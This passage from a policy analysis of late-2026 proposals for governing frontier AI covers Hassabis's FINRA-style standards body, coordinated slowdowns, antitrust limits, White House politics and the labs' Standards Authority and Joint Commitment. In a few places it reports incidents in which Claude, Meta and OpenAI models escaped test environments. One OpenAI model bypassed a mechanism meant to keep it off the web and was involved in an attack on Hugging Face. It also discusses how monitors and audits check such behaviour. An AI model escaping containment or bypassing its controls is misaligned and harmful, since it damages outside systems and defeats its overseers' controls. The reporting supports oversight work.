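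Anthropic's announcement raised the same difficulty. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one set of models and moved on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would expose such a trick. Neither had any evidence, and outsiders have little way to get it.

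In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. They could read a lab's computing records and interview its staff, whereas the pre-release reviews Hassabis proposes would not show whether the lab had slowed down as promised.

A lab would have several reasons to cheat on a slowdown. If the leader stopped for three months, a competitor two months behind could take the lead by carrying on. Even a lab that wanted everyone to slow down might carry on because it expected the others to cheat. The labs would also argue over the starting date, because a six-week ban on pretraining would delay a lab that was about to start a run but not one that had just finished.

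In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They said the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace automated AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The AI Futures Project is more confident about domestic action, and thinks the government needs essentially no further preparation to require American companies to pace their work. A crude order probably could take effect quickly, but the government would still need the missing tools to enforce a precise limit or verify another country's compliance.

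Foreign labs would remain free to continue. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a year-long American slowdown could erase that lead. He believes that even one or two extra years, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, which would require a deal with China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose one, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and ban dangerous research. Verification is central to their proposal because the parties would not trust each other. The Standards Body might help develop verification methods, but it could not negotiate such a treaty.

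### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade. If the labs agreed to hold back better products, their customers would have fewer choices, whatever the labs' motives. The Supreme Court rejected a safety defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers' society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself could be dangerous.

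On September 12, Amodei published his first essay on pacing, in which he acknowledged that some useful kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) recounts that by that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him. Within ten days the companies faced a lawsuit. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) reports the claim that they had coordinated to slow development, potentially harming paying subscribers. The plaintiffs would have to prove an actual agreement, and several executives praising the same essay may not be one. But the suit shows that companies could face legal action if they met to arrange a real slowdown.

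The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Some senators tried to add an exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, though he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

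The suspicion is reasonable even if the companies are sincere. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Holding every lab to the same pace would tend to preserve the leader's position. A broad exemption could also cover talks about prices or customers.

Antitrust specialists mostly favor something narrower. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of them for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a joint slowdown needed special protection. Hardly any wanted Congress to write an exemption. The most common answer was that existing law is adequate but guidance would help, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. One respondent thought a standard-setting organization could address the safety concerns under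 current law. Another feared that agencies would start to weigh safety against competition, which the engineers' case may forbid. Miller similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

Antitrust law probably leaves enough room for shared tests and incident reports. It is much less likely to allow an agreement to stop training for three months, and a business review letter would not prevent private lawsuits like the one in September. Thomas therefore wants Congress to create an antitrust exception for safety coordination through the SRO.

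Federal supervision might offer some protection from antitrust law even without an explicit exception. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the exchange's fixed commissions were immune because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise them. The Standards Body could not rely on that precedent during its voluntary stage, because no statute would give an agency comparable power over it.

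It would be safest for the supervising agency to order the slowdown itself, under a law that said when it could do so and for how long. The labs would then be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another. The Standards Body could recommend the order and check that each lab complied, but the labs' representatives on its board should have no vote on when the slowdown ended.

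## How the plan fared in Washington

Hassabis wanted a federally overseen body, so he needed the Trump administration's support even for the voluntary stage. For about a month he seemed likely to get it. Rival executives praised his essay within days, the Treasury had a similar plan, and officials drafted an executive order. By late August the order had stalled, and in mid-September President Trump said publicly that AI needed no guardrail except a strong president. Most of what is known about the arguments inside the White House comes from anonymous sources.

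### The endorsements

Kahn lists four executives who endorsed the idea outright. Mustafa Suleyman's support was unsurprising, since he co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and now runs Microsoft's AI division. The others were Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block, and Aaron Levie of the software company Box. Block and Box mostly buy frontier models from other companies, so the plan would have required little of them.

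Two of Hassabis's direct competitors were more guarded. Sam Altman called the proposal "thoughtful", and Elon Musk called it "a thoughtful framework overall and certainly a good starting point for discussions". Even mild praise from Musk for a Google executive's plan was unusual, because he had helped found OpenAI partly out of fear that Google would control superpowerful AI. Neither comment included a commitment to submit a model or pay a share of the costs, and Altman had his own plan for an international forum.

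Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the framework "excellent", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. He added that everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems and use the tests "to develop standards to feed into policy". Anthropic wanted a government agency that could block a release, and the part of the plan Clark praised is compatible with that. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the plan, and Axios had heard that he was writing his own memo.

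The most politically useful support came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI czar until the spring and still advised him. Sacks generally opposes anything resembling a licensing regime, but he said the idea had merit and was better than having the government regulate frontier AI directly.

Sacks probably preferred a private body to a federal regulator, and would probably have preferred no regulator at all. In May, officials rewrote a draft order on AI to rule out compulsory licensing, but Sacks told a senior White House official that he still worried voluntary reviews might become compulsory one day, Tech Policy Press reports. Hassabis says the reviews he proposes would become compulsory. The week Hassabis published his essay, Sacks also called the Chinese model Kimi K3 "concerning" and blamed its success on America "tying itself in knots", partly through demands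 for government approval of models.

### The Bessent plan

Bloomberg reported on July 17 that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reprints the story. The regulator would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, and one source said Trump had not yet seen it.

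All of these details come from people who spoke anonymously because the plan was not public. The only official response came from a White House official, also unnamed, who said the administration was considering multiple proposals to keep the US lead in AI and strengthen cybersecurity. Bloomberg noted that Wiles usually joins a policy debate only when it shows signs of political risk for the president and needs a lot of coordination between agencies. Her review therefore suggested that the White House took the plan seriously and expected political trouble from it.

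| | Hassabis's essay | The Bessent plan, as Bloomberg described it |
|---|---|---|
| Model for the body | FINRA | FINRA |
| Supervising agency | Not named | The SEC, in a role still unclear |
| Who helps set the standards | Independent experts, frontier labs and open-source representatives | AI companies and Wall Street firms |
| Funding | Mostly the AI industry | Unknown |
| Tests | Hacking, biology, deception and other dangers | Unknown |
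| Voluntary or compulsory | Voluntary at first, then compulsory | Closer to the voluntary review in the June 2 order |

The two plans were similar in outline, but nobody has shown that one led to the other. Hassabis had briefed administration officials privately for months, so Bessent may well have heard the idea from him. Bessent could also have found it in Thomas's article or Google's white paper, or thought of it himself, since a Treasury secretary would already be familiar with FINRA.

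Banks and other financial institutions had warned Bessent earlier in the year that advanced models could leave critical infrastructure open to attack, including the Federal Reserve systems that banks use to send one another money. Those warnings led him to take a more active part in AI policy, according to anonymous sources cited in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, June 2026).

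The banks' worries may explain why Bessent's plan gave Wall Street a say in the standards, which Hassabis had not suggested. Banks are likely targets of AI-driven hacking and gain nothing from lenient tests, so their representatives might have balanced those of the labs on tests of hacking. They would have had much less reason to press for strict tests for biological risk or for agents escaping their sandboxes.

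Accounts of the plan also differ on who would supervise the regulator. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, wrote in September that the Treasury's FINRA-style body would report to a Treasury official, but gave no source for this (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026). The plan may have changed over the summer, or one of the accounts may be wrong. A Treasury official would lack the SEC's long experience with private regulators.

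### Why the idea seemed likely to succeed

On July 21 Kahn wrote that momentum "seems to be building" for an AI body modeled on FINRA. He thought the White House would like the voluntary start, the distance from government, and the funding, since the labs would pay for the testing instead of taxpayers. He doubted that FINRA was the best model, but thought it might be "the closest thing we are going to get" under this administration.

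The plan also offered officials a way to oversee frontier models without setting up a federal licensing office. The administration publicly championed deregulation and resisted anything like "an FDA for AI", but Axios reported that officials privately admitted they could not leave the industry entirely alone. Fear of cyberattacks had already pushed them into improvised regulation twice that summer. The release of Kimi K3 had also contributed to a sell-off in AI-related stocks, and Bloomberg's sources said that officials then sped up their work on clearer rules for the industry.

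On July 23 Nguyen and colleagues wrote that the industry and the administration "could soon converge" on a FINRA-style regulator. The forecast was reasonable but rested on about a week of friendly comments and a leaked plan that the president had not read. The executives' support also did nothing to settle the disagreements within the administration.

Hassabis was due in Washington that week to lobby for his proposal. There seems to be no public account of whom he met or what they told him. The draft executive order became public after his visit, but this is weak evidence that he persuaded anyone, because Wiles had Bessent's plan before Hassabis arrived.

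### Turmoil at CAISI

Meanwhile, the government's own model-testing office, CAISI, lost its director. On July 20 the conservative news site The Daily Signal reported, citing two anonymous sources, that Chris Fall had resigned (Mitchell, *Head of Federal AI Safety Org Resigns*, 2026). The Commerce Department confirmed it on the record the same day, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). Arvind Raman, the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, became acting head. Kahn reports that nobody gave a reason for Fall's resignation.

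Fall had taken over in April, after the administration, then in conflict with Anthropic, removed Burns for having worked there. 张's *特朗普新任命的“AI沙皇”辞职，白宫AI战略再生变数* cites a Washington Post report, also based on anonymous sources, that Burns had lasted less than a week.

CAISI had lost directors and had also been losing influence. The June 2 order had given the main work on frontier models to other agencies. On June 26 Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). In early July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a program to coordinate work on software vulnerabilities. According to CNBC, cited by 张, the official list of participants included many federal bodies, including the Commerce Department, but not CAISI.

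CAISI still had technical work to do. Anthropic says that CAISI examined Fable 5's safeguards in June, and CAISI later published an assessment of Kimi K3 with its British counterpart. If there was an order to stop publishing, it evidently did not cover Chinese models. But CAISI does not seem to have made the decisions in the dispute over Fable 5.

This turmoil strengthened the case for a private body in one respect. A nonprofit with its own board could have hired and kept Burns regardless of what the White House thought of his last employer. It could also have given some continuity to labs that had dealt with three heads of CAISI since April.

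But the turmoil also weakened the federal half of Hassabis's design. CAISI was the obvious source of technical staff for whichever agency supervised the Standards Body. In late July, its acting director was also running its parent institute, and it was unclear how much authority CAISI still had. Officials who doubted that the government could supervise an AI regulator could have cited these problems, but no public evidence ties them to the fate of the draft order.

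### The draft order stalls

In late August The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials had been circulating a draft order "in recent weeks". Two people who had seen a draft told the publication that it called for a self-regulatory organization for companies that produce state-of-the-art models.

The administration had therefore moved from discussing a plan to drafting an order. On August 28, *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) described the body as a public-private organization that would supervise the release of AI models. It is unclear how much the draft took from Bessent's plan or Hassabis's essay, or whether it included a path to compulsory review.

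The dispute that had delayed an earlier order in May suggests who might have objected to Hassabis's plan. According to Semafor's anonymous sources, Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks persuaded the White House to call off that order, even though it would not have created an official licensing regime. They did so by appealing to officials who wanted AI to advance as fast as possible, including some at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff. OpenAI had supported the order. Tech Policy Press puts Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, on the other side. They considered Anthropic's Mythos a national security emergency, while Sacks and his allies in venture capital considered it a competitive asset that needed protecting from regulators.

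It is not clear that the same people stopped the August draft. Musk and Sacks had both spoken well of Hassabis's idea in July, and Sacks no longer held his White House post. His views still had an advocate there, however. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was said to be carrying on for Sacks and another departing adviser, Sriram Krishnan. Judging from the earlier dispute, officials who had resisted a voluntary review in May had at least as much reason to resist a permanent new regulator in August, but this does not show who blocked the draft or why.

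The officials who wanted more oversight were also fighting among themselves. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reported that Bessent had complained in the spring that Cairncross was moving too slowly. By mid-June, according to Axios' anonymous sources, the clash had deepened and Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved. Cairncross's office had helped handle the request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6. A regulator that Bessent helped design, reporting to the SEC or the Treasury, would have taken over some of that office's work. It is not publicly known whether Cairncross opposed the draft.

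Kimi K3 also raised the question of whether to ban Chinese open models. Hess reports that the White House was considering a ban despite loud objections from Nvidia and other technology companies. A ban would address a different problem from the testing body, which would mainly examine American models. An administration worried chiefly about losing to China might well have found the ban more urgent.

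The August draft had stalled, but it could still have come back if Trump had wanted it. The order postponed in May had come back within two weeks.

### Trump's September remarks

Trump's statements in September made the plan much less likely to succeed in Washington. Around the time of Amodei's September 12 essay on pacing AI development, Trump repeatedly pushed back against calls for safety rules. His September 14 post was the third such response in three days (Scribner 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). He wrote that the only control or guardrails AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country already had one.

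In one post, Trump alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers and said it pleased only China. In another, he asked why industry leaders wanted regulation that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and he compared the safety worries to the allegations behind his first-term impeachments. Schwartz (2026) reported both posts in the Wall Street Journal article *Trump Says AI Doesn’t Need More Guardrails*.

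Trump mentions neither an AI agency nor Bessent's plan in the widely quoted passages. He might not have regarded a voluntary body funded by the labs as the kind of regulation that bankrupts companies. But the draft order needed his signature, and it would have been hard for him to sign an order creating a new overseer soon after saying that he was all the oversight AI needed.

Congress was more anxious. AI dominated Bessent's testimony to the House Financial Services Committee the next day, and members of both parties raised concerns about the technology (Williams, 2026, *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing*).

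Gadinis took Trump's post as a warning about any federal AI regulator. He argues that since *Trump v. Slaughter* every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House, so an AI agency would be only as strict as the president wanted. He applies this argument to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to pause AI development until a new cabinet agency was in place, Senate Republican leader John Thune's proposal for an office that could block a model's release, and the Treasury's proposal for a FINRA-style body. Gadinis overstates the reach of the ruling, but his point also applies to a compulsory Standards Body, since its rules would need an agency's consent.

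He would model an AI standards board on the one that writes international accounting standards. Professional accounting bodies set up a committee to write those standards in 1973, and for a quarter of a century it was, in his words, "a club". The SEC refused to recognize the committee's rules unless it changed. In 2001 it was replaced by a board independent of the industry that funded it. Board members worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and were paid by a foundation they did not control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but has had no other power over it. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards. The AI board would write requirements for frontier labs, and independent auditors would check that each lab had met them.

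This design would give a president less control over the rules than a FINRA-style body would. But accounting took 28 years to adopt it, and the accountants reformed their standards body only after the SEC refused to accept its work. Labs that designed their own standards body in the fall of 2026 would need similar pressure, and Trump's posts gave them little reason to expect it from Washington.

Two weeks later, on September 29, Trump changed his tone and announced that he and a group of AI executives had signed an accord providing for internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

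## The standards body the companies began planning themselves

On September 15, the day after Trump wrote that AI needed no guardrail except a strong president, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), OpenAI traced the idea to Hassabis's proposal for a self-regulatory organization modeled on FINRA.

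*Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (Constellation Research, 2026) predicted on July 14 that Hassabis's support would give the idea much more weight, and it evidently did among his competitors. That same week, *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all wanted independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role. After the draft executive order stalled, their companies could start on what they agreed about without resolving that disagreement.

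### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Information, citing people familiar with the plan, reported on September 24 that the three companies had tentatively named the organization the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had first wanted federal oversight but now planned to go ahead without it. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarizes the report and later coverage of what the organization would do.

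The Standards Authority would write rules on how developers test models before release, when they report safety incidents, and how outside auditors become certified. Setting a standard for a test is a smaller job than running one. A standard might require, for example, that a developer give its model at least 50 attempts to break into a simulated company network, with the safety filters off, and publish the success rate. The developer or an auditor could then run the test. Hassabis's Standards Body would write the test, run it and eventually decide whether the model had passed. It is unclear who would run the tests under the companies' plan.

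Incident reporting is a bigger part of this plan than of Hassabis's, which would only have labs work with the Standards Body on critical vulnerabilities found after release. Outsiders have learned about incidents inside the labs mostly from the companies responsible. Gadinis notes that California has required the largest developers to report serious incidents within 15 days since January. A private standard would therefore add the most if it also covered near misses or required the companies to warn one another quickly.

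Certified auditors would be useful too. Gadinis wrote in mid-September that California had just registered its AI inspectors but that nobody had given them a written standard to inspect against.

The biggest open question is enforcement. The companies had not set out any enforcement powers by late September, and a private organization can punish its members only in ways they have agreed to. It could publish a bad result, charge a penalty or expel the member. Expulsion from FINRA is severe because nearly every brokerage that deals with the public has to belong. An AI company expelled from the Standards Authority could keep selling its models, and would lose only what membership was worth to its customers.

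Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes guidance on testing. If the Standards Authority cannot enforce its standards, it may add little to the Forum's work beyond common rules on incidents and a list of approved auditors.

The working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive. It is unclear whether other developers would join, who would sit on the board, or how the founders would divide the cost.

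### The September 29 order

Five days after The Information's report, Trump met AI executives at the White House and signed two documents. One was an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), which is mainly about vocabulary. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". "Super Intelligence", or SI, becomes the government's preferred term in official documents and communications, according to Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The president's science adviser got 60 days, or until November 28, to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

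Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than people at almost everything. The federal government will now use nearly the same word in its documents for ordinary chatbots. The legal definition could matter if Congress uses it in a law on testing, because a definition that covers all AI would not help identify which models are powerful enough to need a review.

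The order may explain the new name AISI used for CAISI in October, the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence". But swapping the terms alone would not have produced that name, so somebody may have decided separately to change it. News coverage describes the order as a change of terminology. It mentions no new duties for CAISI and no regulator like the one in the August draft.

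### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The other document was a two-page voluntary agreement titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists its signatories as Trump, Sundar Pichai of Google's parent company Alphabet, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

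The group is wider than the three companies behind the Standards Authority. Huang's signature is the most surprising, because two weeks earlier he had called warnings about AI destroying humanity "irresponsible" and unscientific. Microsoft is not on the list, although its chief executive had endorsed Hassabis's plan in July.

#### What the companies promised

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking, biology and chemistry, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team would check that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it reveals. An independent outside auditor or evaluator would assess the same controls. An independent committee of the company's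 board would receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company dealt with any problems.

Zuckerberg told reporters the aim was to give customers and the public confidence that "the technology works in the way that we intend", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). He called the agreement a start.

The outside auditor has a different job from Hassabis's testers. An auditor assessing hacking risks might check that the company ran its own tests on schedule, that its monitors raise an alarm when a model probes a network, and that somebody responds. Hassabis's testers would have the model attack a simulated network and see how far it got. A company whose hacking tests were too easy could pass the audit, because its controls would be working as designed.

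Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies had already adopted several of the practices. Those practices did not prevent a series of incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed cases in which models reached beyond their test environments.

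#### The Hugging Face attack as a test case

The Joint Commitment goes further than Hassabis's plan in covering models during training. His review would have come too late for the July attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the model responsible. OpenAI disclosed in August that this model had bypassed an internal mechanism meant to keep it off the web. Under the Joint Commitment, an internal team and then an outside auditor should have checked that mechanism.

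They might still have missed the flaw, or found it and failed to persuade anyone to fix it. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported, drawing on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the attack and that executives had pushed for faster testing. Duball relays the report in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. If the report is accurate, OpenAI already had people who could see the danger but nobody willing to overrule the executives.

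The board committee is supposed to solve that problem. It could work if staff and auditors can reach the committee without going through the chief executive, and if its members are prepared to delay a product. Gadinis is skeptical of such structures because OpenAI designed its nonprofit board to check its chief executive, and he recalls that the board failed to do so once the two came into conflict.

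#### Who may audit, and who enforces

The Joint Commitment does not define who may act as an auditor, what makes one independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An evaluator might agree to examine only a few controls and then issue a favorable report, which customers could mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. A firm might also audit controls that it had designed for the company.

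Desai wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, publish their methods, disclose business ties, have their work independently reviewed and explain in every report what they left out. Her firm sells AI audits, so she would profit from strict rules on who may do them, but the gap she describes is real. She also warns that smaller developers could not take part if audits became too expensive.

The standards body could build on some existing work. Deutscher mentions an auditing framework that the startup AIUC released in 2025, with input from several AI companies and more than 250 executives at large corporations. Desai says that the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, now offers AIUC's certification alongside its established audits of companies' security controls, and that the certification includes retesting AI agents every quarter.

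The Standards Authority reportedly plans to certify auditors, which could supply the missing rules. The companies would then be paying both the auditors and the organization that certifies them. A certification committee with no members from the companies would reduce that conflict of interest.

The Joint Commitment creates no new legal requirements, and the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump told reporters that he was considering a ten-person AI safety committee.

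Duball notes that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors, but left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The omission matters because the FTC can act against companies that deceive their customers. If a company told customers that it had independent audits and then skipped them, the FTC might have a case, whatever the agreement's legal status. But the FTC's chair answers to the president, who has just told the companies to police themselves.

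### The three arrangements compared

| | Hassabis's Standards Body | The Standards Authority, as reported | The Joint Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models from any country that pass benchmark thresholds | Unclear. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are the founders | Frontier models that the six signatories train or deploy |
| Testing | The Standards Body tests each model for up to 30 days before release, with federal agencies and the National Laboratories | It sets standards for tests before release. Who would run them is unclear | Each company monitors its own models, and an outside auditor checks the controls |
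| Board | Independent majority, plus industry, government and open-source members | Unclear | No joint board. Each company has an independent committee of its own directors |
| Funding | Mostly industry | Unclear, but presumably the founders | No joint fund. Each company presumably pays its own costs |
| Government supervision | Yes, by an agency he does not name | None | None, although the president signed it |
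| Power to block a release | None at first. Later, a model must pass to enter the US market | Unclear | Nobody outside the company |
| Slowdown | Could coordinate one among the labs | Unclear | None reported |

The main feature of Hassabis's plan is a single outside organization that tests every frontier model itself and eventually decides which ones may enter the US market. Neither private arrangement includes one. The Standards Authority retains his idea of common standards for tests, his interest in outside auditors and, presumably, industry funding. Its board may still get an independent majority, but only if the founders choose to give up control.

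The two private arrangements could complement each other. The six signatories of the Joint Commitment promise to hire auditors, and the Standards Authority could decide what those auditors must check and how well qualified they must be. For that to work across the industry, Meta and xAI would have to accept standards from an organization that three of their competitors founded. The signatories could instead use their regular meetings to write separate standards, and developers might then choose whichever set was easier to meet.

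### What changes without federal supervision

The loss of federal supervision may make little difference at first, because Hassabis's plan also begins with a voluntary stage. It matters more later, because his plan had a vague route from voluntary tests to compulsory ones. Without one, the Standards Authority could develop excellent tests and still have no power over a developer that refused to take them.

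A supervising agency would also have given outsiders somewhere to complain, as the SEC does for brokerages. If the Standards Authority adopted an easy test for hacking, or a test of agents that happened to suit Google's models better than Meta's, nobody outside the organization could order it to write a better one.

Some tests, such as tests of a model's advice on nuclear weapons, would need the government's help. An organization without government oversight can still cooperate with the government, as Anthropic and OpenAI already do with CAISI. But the Standards Authority would have to negotiate for that help, and officials could withdraw it.

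The slowdown would probably be the hardest part of Hassabis's design to revive, because the antitrust risk is greatest when no statute or government order backs the agreement.

Leaving the government out also helps the companies, because an organization with no government powers avoids most of the constitutional problems that a compulsory SRO would face. It can choose its own board, pay market salaries and replace a weak test within days. No agency has to approve its standards, so the president cannot veto them, although the administration can put pressure on a lab in other ways, as it did with the export controls in June.

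#### Pressure from courts and customers

Without a supervising agency, someone else would have to give the companies a reason to follow the standards. Customers could refuse to buy from a developer that lacks a certified audit. Banks and hospitals already ask many of their suppliers for security audits.

Lawsuits could also give companies a reason to follow the standard. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic warned investors before its stock market launch that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A court deciding whether a developer had been careless could consider whether the developer had followed the industry's own standard. But this would also give companies a reason to keep the standard lenient, since a strict one would be easier to break and would help plaintiffs.

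Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, does not think private promises can reduce the risks. In remarks to NPR that Duball quotes, he said the only way to do so was "robust legal liability", together with regulation and a change in the race that drives companies to make unsafe decisions. But lawsuits usually come after the harm, and Hassabis's review was meant to come before it.

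### The debate over private self-regulation

Trump argues that the companies should police themselves because frontier models are so complex that it is "very hard" for outsiders to get into them. The companies do know their models best, but METR's three-week trial at Anthropic suggests that outsiders can learn enough to be useful if a company lets them in.

Gadinis makes a better case for keeping the government at a distance. He argues that AI companies have already built much of what a regulator would ask for. DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts before it released AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, and it once refused to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras. This spring METR spent a month with unreleased models from four labs at once. Gadinis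 thinks the companies still lack an independent check that they follow their procedures, and he proposes a written standard and a corps of auditors to provide it.

These are favorable examples, and the number of cases Microsoft reviewed does not show how often it said no. Gadinis also claims that the EU copied the companies' system almost intact in its AI Act. That seems overstated, since the act adds legal duties and fines that no company had imposed on itself. Neither objection undermines his main point that an auditor with a clear standard would be better than a company checking its own work, and that auditors can start without action by Congress or the president.

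The plan for the Standards Authority follows only part of his advice. He wants the people who write the standard to be independent of the industry that pays them, as the people who set international accounting standards have been since 2001. If three labs choose the board and can replace it, the Standards Authority will look more like the accountants' "club" that existed before then. Accounting standards also have force because governments require companies to use them, but no law would require anyone to use the Standards Authority's.

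The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls the commitment "in many ways a positive step" toward a self-regulatory standard, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. In July, Cato had attacked the government's secret reviews as disguised licensing. Its qualified support for the Joint Commitment is consistent with that complaint, because the commitment doesn't require companies to get an official's permission to release a model.

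Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticized self-regulation that month at the HumanX conference in Amsterdam. Both men have held top jobs at large technology companies, which suggests they understand the industry.

In a fuller version of the objection, ARI accepts that the labs' expertise should inform the rules, but argues that companies that might benefit from weak oversight cannot write the rules that bind them. It adds that over the past year developers have backslid on safety commitments and allegedly reinterpreted requirements they had set for themselves. This is probably the best evidence against relying on the Joint Commitment, because the signatories include companies that have weakened earlier promises under competitive pressure they still face.

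Smaller developers have a different worry, that their biggest competitors will write the standards. On September 13 Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but said that "the dispute is over who writes them". A voluntary organization could not stop Cohere from selling its models, but if large customers insisted on certification, Cohere would have to meet its competitors' standards. The objection therefore becomes more serious if the Standards Authority succeeds. The founders could answer it by giving smaller companies seats and votes before writing the first standard.

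The founders do not seem to think a private body is enough. Altman told the UN Security Council on September 23 that his company would slow down, and he asked for national and international standards for frontier AI, Stan reports. OpenAI also wants the US government to lead on worldwide standards for self-improving AI. Amodei still wants the government to be able to block a release. OpenAI and Anthropic, at least, seem to see the Standards Authority as something to build while they wait for legislation.

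### The position in early December

Hassabis had hoped his Standards Body would be operating before the end of 2026. The companies' schedule allowed their version to start in early 2027, so they might miss his target even without delays. It is unclear how far the Standards Authority had progressed by early December, including whether it had a chief executive, members beyond the founders or any written rules.

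More than a month after signing the Joint Commitment, the signatories still had not decided who may audit them or what independence requires. On November 6 Desai urged them to settle both questions.

Meanwhile, the companies continued to sign voluntary agreements. LaCasse reported on December 4, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft had accepted the ten Dumfries House Principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that works on British-American relations, drafted the principles after King Charles invited AI developers and others to a meeting in Scotland.

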